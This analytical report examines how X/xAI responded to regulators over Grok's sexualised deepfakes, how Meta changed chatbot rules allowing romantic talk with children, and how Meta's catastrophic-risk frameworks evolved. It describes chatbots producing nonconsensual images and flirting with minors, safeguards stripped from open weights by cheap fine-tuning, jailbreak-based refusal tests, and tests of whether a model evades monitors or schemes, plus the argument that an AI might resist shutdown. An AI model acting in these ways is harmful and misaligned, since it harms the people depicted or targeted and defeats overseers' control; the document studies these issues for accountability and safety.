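| Early January 2026 | Complaints from users, campaigners and the press | X warns users about illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | – |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline expires | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
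| By 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok, and Ofcom opens a formal investigation | – |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes, even for paying users |
| 16 January | California demands that xAI stop the images | – |
| Late January | 35 attorneys general demand lasting safeguards, and xAI faces a class action | – |
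| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | – |
| By 14 October | Ofcom finds that some unverified accounts can see pornography on X | X closes the gap immediately |

Ofcom's deadline probably explains the timing of the first restriction, which X imposed on the day the deadline expired. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) presents the restriction as a response to the Malaysian and Indonesian bans. But the Malaysian ban, at least, seems to have come after the restriction, since Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026) carries a photograph of the block taking effect on 12 January, three days later.

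The second restriction is harder to attribute to one government. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his investigation the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). But before X announced the details that day, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had welcomed news that it was taking action, as Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing* (2026) reports. X was therefore probably preparing the change before California acted. *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes* (Tsimitakis, 2026) credits pressure from the EU.

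The warning to users is the only response in the table that may have followed criticism alone. Both restrictions on Grok came after Ofcom had contacted X, and the stricter one came after two countries had blocked Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

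However, all this happened in about two weeks. X may have needed some of that time to build the restrictions, and it might eventually have introduced them without any threat. Starmer's office thought the first restriction proved X could move quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

Researchers had some influence, but the totals CCDH published on 22 January cannot have caused either restriction, because both came earlier. Campaigners also called for app stores to remove the service. The European Commission did not send Apple and Google formal questions about nudification apps in general until that December.

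### Whether the restrictions worked

Starmer's office complained that X had merely turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". The first restriction probably did some good, since free users could no longer make the images and paying users are easier to identify. But subscribers could still use Grok to digitally undress anyone.

The second restriction had large gaps. It applied to the public Grok account on X but reportedly not to the Grok assistant there, and parts of it depended on the user's location. On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). Engadget reported a week later that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people. Reuters later found that Grok would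 make sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

X was also slow to remove existing images. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that when she reported images of herself, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes her legal complaint, which no court has yet tested.

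Still, the group of 35 attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume of such images, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*. They wanted proof that the safeguards would last. They also asked xAI to let users decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

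The gaps in X's restrictions on Grok roughly match the limits of British law. X restricted Grok most firmly in public posts, where Ofcom had power over it, and left the standalone app open. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate that app for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover images made in a private exchange with a chatbot. X may have conceded only where it had to, but a company acting in good faith might also have started with public posts, where the images did the most visible harm.

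### Did the company weaken its safeguards on purpose?

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could have missed the problem or lacked the time to fix it, so its size alone does not show that anyone chose to allow the images.

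In a lawsuit filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win tens of millions of new users for a product that was behind its rivals. He cites its marketing of a "spicy mode" and Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model. The prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

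Anyone can check the marketing and the prompt, but the motive is harder to establish. An instruction to assume good intent can stop a chatbot from refusing innocent questions, and people often call adult women girls. The same instruction is much riskier when the model edits a stranger's photograph. Virginia's suit draws heavily on press investigations, so it adds little independent evidence about what executives intended. French prosecutors went further and suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, but this is also unproven.

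X's own risk assessments suggest neglect. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X had published three of these assessments without covering Grok in any of them, even though it had built Grok into the platform. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have read the law as excluding a chatbot made by another company. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it in either case.

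SpaceXAI, which AsiaOne calls SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded to the November lawsuits by saying that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that some users evade its safeguards, but it doesn't address Virginia's main allegation that the company removed safeguards or never built them.

### The company's defence

Musk argues on free-speech grounds that Grok should be able to make whatever the law allows. On 14 January he wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in an R-rated film. He called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary with the law elsewhere.

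Musk's own standard excludes real people, so the good case for letting adults make fictional images that they could legally see in a film does not cover the images behind the scandal. He appeared to blame those images on "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts. Hacking could explain a few strange results, but it is implausible as the cause of a large share of Grok's output when users got the images by asking in plain words.

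The company's other main argument is that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make. British law partly supports this, since creating such an image or asking for one is an offence. In November, SpaceXAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said people who try to make it should face prosecution.

The company has acted on this argument in court. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it sued a man it accused of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. By late November it had brought at least three federal suits of this kind. The suits may deter some abuse, and they also help SpaceXAI present itself as a victim of its users while it defends itself against lawsuits from them.

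But a user's guilt does not clear the company, because Grok made the images and posted them from its own account, on a platform with the same owner. The company also controlled which images Grok would make. Virginia says most major AI developers had designed their products to refuse requests like these, and X blocked at least some such requests within two weeks.

### The legal record by December 2026

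In January the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Ofcom's investigation of X must not take "months and months". On 14 October, after reviewing X's conduct for nine months, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had found that people using some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, although this was not directly related to Grok. X fixed the problem at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings on the rest.

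The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. It concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle writes that the US government is putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly, which could make a large fine less likely.

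In the United States, California's attorney general accused xAI of violating the state's civil laws (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Baltimore sued in March, alleging that xAI had misled consumers by promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. Virginia and Oregon also used consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and argues that X's statements in January about its new restrictions were misleading.

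Private plaintiffs have sued too. A class action filed in January alleges that Grok's makers did little or nothing to prevent the images, as Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports. In August a Wyoming woman joined a suit alleging that Grok had generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child, Mullick (2026) reports in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*. Al-Khatahtbeh filed her suit in November.

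On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). Joining SpaceX could expose X and Grok to a larger fine, because the 7% limit rises with the group's turnover. If regulators counted all of SpaceX's turnover, the limit would be about $1.3 billion, based on its annualised revenue in early 2026.

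### Why the company retreated

X restricted the feature within days of Ofcom's first contact and tightened the restriction after two countries had blocked Grok, so at least some pressure affected its decisions. This fits the decision rule if Musk thought criticism alone was unlikely to cause a loss and gained something from carrying on. If the possible loss is 100, the cost of changing is 10 and the defiance reward is 15, the company refuses to change as long as the chance of loss is below 0.25. Criticism from researchers might leave that chance at 0.05, while a regulator that can fine the company or have its site blocked could quickly raise it to 0.3.

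However, the episode can be explained without a defiance reward. Many people were using the image feature, and restricting it meant losing some of that use even if nobody enjoyed watching Musk refuse his critics. In the rule, this loss is part of the cost of changing. A cost of 25 and no defiance reward would produce the same behaviour. Musk's jokes and xAI's automatic "Legacy Media Lies" replies to journalists suggest that he also enjoyed the defiance, but they do not show how much it affected his decisions.

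The threats that prompted X to act in January have so far led to long investigations. If these ended without serious penalties, Musk would have some reason to take the next threat from a regulator less seriously.

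## Meta's chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's rules had allowed its AI chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted the rule after a reporter asked about it, and over the next 14 months it repeatedly tightened the limits on teenagers' use of its chatbots. By then dozens of states were suing the company over what Facebook and Instagram did to children. In 2026 those cases produced a judgment of nearly $1 billion and a settlement of up to $18 billion.

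### What the rules allowed

The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz reviewed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks. One reply marked as acceptable complimented the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

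Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which Meta confirmed was authentic. The company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play after Reuters sent questions in early August, before the article came out on the 14th. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on these conversations inconsistently.

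The limit at age 13 suggests that someone had thought about how far a chatbot could go with children of different ages, which is hard to reconcile with a simple oversight. Still, reviewers can easily miss a bad example in 200 pages, and the drafters had noted that the examples did not necessarily show ideal behaviour.

Stone told Reuters that Meta had not revised other passages the reporter had asked about. One rule Horwitz described let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Another let it write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer. Meta had no comment on either.

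This contrast is good evidence for sensitisation, because the same reporter asked all the questions, about the same document, in the same month. Meta had been criticised over racism before too, but the 2020 advertiser boycott over hate speech had cost Facebook very little. Child safety had already led to lawsuits from most states and a Senate hearing at which Zuckerberg apologised to parents. Meta seems to have moved fastest on the subject that had hurt it most. Still, almost nobody would publicly defend the passages about children, and Meta had loosened its rules on offensive speech that January, so it may simply have disagreed with critics about the rest.

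### What Meta changed afterwards

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation the day after the article appeared. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. The Illinois Attorney General, who helped lead the group, says it asked the companies to ensure that chatbots did not have sexually inappropriate conversations with children. In September the FTC ordered Meta, xAI and several other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to young users.

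| Date | Meta's change | Events around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Deletes the passages on romantic role-play with children | Reuters sends questions |
| 29 August 2025 | Says it is training chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and limits which AI characters they can use | Hawley's investigation and the attorneys general's letter |
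| 17 October 2025 | Announces that parents will be able to turn off private chats with AI characters | The FTC's inquiry |
| 23 January 2026 | Says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version is ready | New Mexico's trial begins ten days later |
| 16 July 2026 | Announces alerts to parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide | The New Mexico judge is preparing his ruling |
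| 5 October 2026 | Lets parents see which topics their children raise in the Meta AI app | Meta has settled with 48 states |

The two most recent changes appear in ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) and Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

Meta's first response required only deleting a few passages. Suspending the AI characters was a much larger concession, since Meta gave up some use by teenagers, and it came more than five months after the article. The approaching trial may explain the timing better than the original criticism. However, retraining a chatbot and building parental controls take time, so a company acting in good faith might also have started with the quickest fix.

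Critics said that Meta had acted too late. In a letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey's office argued that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public, which the senator took as evidence that it had "no regard for child safety". He had first written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, almost two years earlier. The Wall Street Journal had also reported, before the leak, that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. Markey was slightly wrong about the timing, since Meta acted when it received Reuters's questions, before the article appeared. This hardly weakens his criticism, because Meta had still not changed the rules until Reuters contacted it.

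The changes were also partial. As Hutchinson reports, parents can see the subjects of their children's conversations but not the conversations themselves. There is a reasonable case for this limit, because a teenager may need to ask about something happening at home. More seriously, Meta declined to give Reuters the revised rules, so outsiders had to test the chatbots themselves to find out whether the changes had worked. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that documents like the leaked one are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave, and that he wanted AI developers to be more open about such decisions.

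### Why a company that fears criticism might approve such rules

Earlier scandals over children do not seem to have made Meta cautious enough to reject the rules in the first place. The staff who approved the rules included lawyers and public policy specialists, who had more reason than most to know how much trouble those scandals had caused.

One explanation is that people outside the company could not see the rules. The chance of loss, p, in the decision rule has two parts:

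p = q × s

where q is the chance that outsiders discover a practice and s is the chance that their criticism then causes a loss. Suppose the possible loss is 100 and banning romantic role-play would cost 10 in lost use. If years of scandal have raised s to 0.8 but q is only 0.1, p is 0.08. The expected loss is 8, and the company keeps the rule. When a reporter calls with a copy of the document, q rises to 1 and the expected loss to 80, so the company deletes the rule immediately.

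If this explanation is right, Meta was sensitised to criticism about children, but only to criticism it expected. Inoculation could also explain the approval, if staff had heard so many complaints about children that the prospect of another no longer worried them. Haste or carelessness could explain it too. Horwitz's account doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The quick deletion therefore counts against inoculation only for criticism that is already public. The approval matters just as much to AI safety researchers, because much of what worries them also happens inside companies. If a developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities, outsiders may not find out for years, so a company that reacts only to exposure has little reason to run the test.

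### New Mexico's case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, long before the leak. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state avoided this defence by suing over Meta's own conduct in designing its products and describing them to the public.

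One of the case's two parts fell under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which bans misleading statements about goods and services. Torrez argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite warnings from its own employees. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $5,000 per violation. The jury had to count the people under 18 who would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. In March 2026 it found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each, a total of $375 million.

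The second part concerned public nuisance, a legal claim against people who unreasonably interfere with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to argue that a court could make the factory stop polluting but could not shut it down. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as pollution that had spread from Meta's apps to schools, hospitals and the police.

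On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). He cut the proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared responsibility. The two awards total $942 million, less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's shares fell by half a percent (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*).

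Chatbots were a small part of the New Mexico case. An expert on online child exploitation testified that both adults and teenagers could use Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations, and described the dangers to minors. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with the chatbots, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor. According to Stone, company policy already prohibited much of this. The order made the restrictions legally binding, so New Mexico can return to court if Meta violates them.

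Biedscheid credited Meta with "significant improvements to adolescent protections" during the lawsuit. He adopted many of the measures Meta had proposed, but barred it from weakening the minimum protections for five years unless the state or the court agreed. This condition may matter more than the fine, because Meta had ended US fact-checking and closed CrowdTangle when it no longer wanted them. He also ordered Meta to keep giving researchers access to platform data, and let university boards decide who qualifies.

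Meta said it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to the news site Source NM, and said he would ask for the money in the meantime. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during any appeal. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new protections, which apply only in New Mexico.

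Some of Meta's harshest critics also opposed the ruling. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026) argued that judges lack the expertise to design software and that most research has not found social media inherently harmful to children. Meta's experts had testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found the state's experts more convincing, including one who estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The scientific dispute is real, but it has less bearing on the chatbot orders, because the judgment that a chatbot should not flirt with a child does not depend on studies of teenage depression.

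### The settlement with the other states

A federal trial of the states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August. The California Attorney General said the case concerned both features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use and Meta's misleading statements about the risks. Eight days later Meta agreed to settle for up to $18 billion, according to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states in trial over teen social media addiction* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

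Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, subject to the court's approval. If it pays in equal instalments, each will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida did not join the settlement, and its attorney general called the amount "peanuts". Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day, according to Newsday.

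Meta (2026) presented the agreement as building on its longstanding efforts to support teenagers and their parents. It promised daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, night-time blocks on its apps and muted notifications during school hours. It also urged TikTok and YouTube to do the same. Meta has an interest in this, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Biedscheid had given a similar reason for refusing to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, that limits on Meta alone would harm it while its competitors carried on.

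The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, instead credited years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general, and said that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts would continue. EPIC also noted that the states relied heavily on Meta's own internal research. Meta's leaders had worried about producing such evidence since Haugen's disclosures, and the cases gave them more reason to worry.

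In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case over false statements about data privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Experts told Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, that Meta had good grounds for a reduction on appeal. Even if the penalty were cut to a fifth, it would equal the FTC's 2019 fine.

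### Who gets heard

Meta changed its chatbots mostly because of pressure from journalists, parents, child-safety groups and state officials. AI safety researchers played little part. The successful critics wanted some of the same things as the researchers, such as testing before release and honest disclosure of risks, but they could point to children whom the products had already harmed. Parents also vote, so politicians in both parties have a reason to listen to them.

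Torrez's department offers New Mexico's case as a blueprint, and he hopes other governments will follow it. The consumer protection suits over Grok rest on a similar argument, although Baltimore filed its suit before the nuisance ruling. An argument based on a company's own conduct may suit chatbots even better than social media, because a chatbot's replies do not come from another user. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, drew this distinction when she spoke to Horwitz about the leaked rules, but said the legal questions were still unanswered.

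The same approach would be much harder to use against the risks that concern AI safety researchers. New Mexico's jury could count 75,000 young people, but a model that might someday help someone make a biological weapon has no victims yet. Under the state's nuisance law, a court can stop an activity that is highly likely to cause harm, but not one whose danger is "merely uncertain or contingent". A false statement about safety can be enough for a deception claim, even if no disaster has occurred. But such a claim requires the developer to have made statements, and prosecutors would have few to challenge if it publishes little about its tests.

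## Meta and warnings of catastrophic risk, from Llama to Muse

Meta published its first policy on catastrophic AI risk in February 2025, two years after the first Llama model leaked. In 2023 its chief AI scientist said it was ridiculous to fear that AI threatens humanity. By November 2026 its chief AI officer was warning that people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. Criticism from safety researchers may have contributed to this change, but new laws, new managers and competition with other developers explain more of it.

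### The Llama leak and the case for openness

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights online for public download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, worried about fraud, malware and harassment, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before the release. Six weeks later Meta deliberately made Llama 2 available for anyone to download and allowed most businesses to use it. That September a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against what they called "irreversible proliferation".

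The protesters were right that Meta could not undo a release. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retrain it, block a user or switch it off. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, deleting the original does nothing to the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. In October 2023 researchers at Palisade Research, a safety organisation, reported doing this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

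This weakens the assurances that Meta (2023) gave the British government before its AI Safety Summit. Meta said that staff, contractors and outside firms had tried to make Llama 2 misbehave, and that it had tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them. Removing the mitigations would do little harm if the findings were marginal, but anyone with the weights could also remove them from a more dangerous model, where they would matter a great deal.

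Meta's main argument for openness was that thousands of outside developers would find and fix faults faster than one company could. Zuckerberg added in a July 2024 essay that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models. Nobody has shown that Llama 2 contributed to a catastrophe, and academics used it widely, including for safety research. The critics' better argument was that a company that releases every model will eventually release a dangerous one.

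But Meta had not promised to release every model. It told the British government that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences".

### Yann LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025. In June 2023 he called fears that AI posed a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

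LeCun argued that language models learn mostly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world, so they are much further from human intelligence than they seem. He also thought that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and engineers need not build it into machines. He expected engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they had with jet engines.

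Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argued against him in a public debate in Toronto that month. The usual reply to LeCun's second argument is that even an AI system that did not want power for its own sake could seek money or computers, or resist being switched off, because that would help it achieve almost any other goal. The comparison with jet engines also depends on engineers being able to learn from failures and withdraw faulty products, but they cannot withdraw released weights.

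LeCun plainly disagreed with his critics, which is different from discounting them. The decision rule can show the difference if it includes the company's own view of the danger. Let b be the chance, in the company's opinion, that the harm critics describe will happen, and H the weight it gives to that harm. The company then changes course when

p × L + b × H > C + R

Suppose past scandals have lowered p to 0.05, L is 100, C is 10 and R is 0. If the company thinks the critics are wrong, b is 0 and it refuses, because 5 is less than 10. If b is 0.01 and H is 1,000, the left side rises to 15 and the company acts, even though it still expects little harm from criticism. Scandals could lower p, and arguments like LeCun's would lower b.

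A new law or a lawsuit should raise p, while evidence that models have become more dangerous should raise b. LeCun's willingness to argue in public is also poor evidence of discounting, because discounting predicts silence. But his opinion suited Meta's business, and Zuckerberg, not LeCun, decided whether to release the models.

### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta and other developers promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the next summit, in Paris. The promise therefore explains the timing better than any particular criticism, although researchers had long wanted developers to adopt such policies.

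The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, described how people might cause them, and asked how much a model would help. Meta was to stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" threshold, and not release it if it reached the "high" threshold.

The first of these responses was less strict than it sounds, because only a very dangerous model would trigger it. According to the change log in the later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model that made an attack ten times easier might not meet that standard if a determined group could have carried out the attack without it.

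The framework also left out loss of control, the danger that many AI safety researchers worry about most. It defined frontier AI as models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a developer slightly behind its rivals could build a dangerous model that the policy didn't cover. Meta was behind when its Llama 4 models disappointed developers that April.

### The EU code and open release

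When Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, Joel Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would slow the development of advanced models in Europe. More than 40 European companies also thought the rules burdensome and had recently asked the Commission to delay parts of the act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence that it thought catastrophic risks were unimportant. A company could accept the code's aims and still object to making promises that regulators might use against it. The code may also have been harder for developers of open models to follow, because it expects them to keep monitoring risks after release. However, if Meta had objected only to the chapters on copyright and transparency, it could have signed just the safety and security chapter, as xAI did.

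Twelve days after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Many people read this as a retreat from openness. Meta had expressed a similar reservation in 2023, but Zuckerberg now emphasised it.

Critics of open release got some of what they wanted, though Meta's reasons were probably commercial. Meta had just paid about $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It was also offering researchers very high pay. After spending so much to catch up, Meta had less reason to give its best model to competitors.

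Meta now also sells access to its models, which it had previously said it did not need to do. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced that customers could use its most capable models through a paid API and a coding product. Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) reported that Meta had not said whether it would release the weights, a decision that affects how it must file in Europe.

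### The revised framework

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". The change log supports part of this description.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response at the critical threshold | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response at the high threshold | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
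| Main standard | Uniquely enables a threat scenario | Substantially contributes to one |
| Catastrophic risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those with comparable dangerous capabilities, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety reports | No defined criteria | One for each frontier release |

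More models now trigger a response, but the main responses are weaker. The difference in practice may be smaller than the table suggests, because the 2025 version also called for Meta to look for safeguards before resuming development or releasing a model. Still, a commitment to stop gives outsiders a clearer standard to hold a developer to than a commitment to proceed if the developer finds the risk acceptable.

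The tests usually begin with a version of the model that has no safeguards. For hacking, Meta first uses simple exercises in which the model must break into a single target. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving problems in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and cannot deploy it until it has finished harder tests. This threshold is cautious, because a model that solves a problem on only 13% of single attempts would reach it (1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 75%).

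Meta's criteria for safeguards are less demanding. For example, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could help someone make biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use known techniques to get around the safeguards. Meta says it may set a higher bar for more dangerous models.

Meta looks for two kinds of loss of control. It might no longer be able to tell before release whether a model is safe, or it might no longer be able to monitor the model in use. Its first checks include whether a model can consistently finish programming tasks that would take a professional two hours, and whether it can carry out a second, competing task without doing much worse at its main one. A model that passes one of these checks gets harder tests, including one in which it must recognise that it is being monitored and avoid detection.

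Models that pass the early checks also have to meet standards for behaviour, and Meta gives a minimum score of 40% on MASK as an example. Since this is a minimum, higher scores presumably mean more honesty, so a model could lie on up to 60% of the questions and still meet it. xAI's former limit was stricter, at half. But Meta treats the score as one factor in a wider assessment, and its tests for evading monitors address Stein-Perlman's main objection to relying on MASK.

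Meta probably made many of the new commitments because of the law. California's SB 53, which had taken effect three months earlier, also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Meta's promises to produce safety reports and protect employees who report violations resemble that law's requirements, and its addition of loss of control matches the EU code that it had refused to sign.

Some of Meta's commitments go further than the California law. The company promised to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave and to report whether training had encouraged scheming or made a model's reasoning harder to follow. Researchers had asked for this kind of disclosure, but Meta's new laboratory had also recruited many people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where similar documents were already common. The new hires explain these commitments at least as well as outside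 pressure does.

### Safety reports and outside tests for Muse

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's laboratory, in April 2026. It announced a safety report on 8 April and dated the full document 28 April. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that using the model in the Meta AI assistant posed acceptable risks in all three areas. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that coordinates several AI agents to work on a hard question. Meta found that this coordination did not move the model to a higher risk threshold.

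Outsiders contributed to some of the testing. The security company Irregular tested Muse Spark on multi-stage attacks and smaller hacking tasks as part of a new collaboration with Meta, according to *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta also used PropensityBench, which tests whether a model will choose a dangerous course of action under pressure. Researchers at the university developed PropensityBench with Scale AI, the company Wang had run and Meta partly owned, but Meta ran the test itself.

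Meta applied the new thresholds to its July update, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta (2026) reported that, before safeguards, the model reached the high threshold in some areas, though not for loss of control. It said its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model. A company interested only in appearances could have reported a less embarrassing rating, but it would have risked breaking California's law if its tests contradicted that rating.

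Muse Wonder followed on 12 October with a model card. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would reach the high threshold for chemical and biological weapons. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every area. It called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said a full report with more safety tests would come soon.

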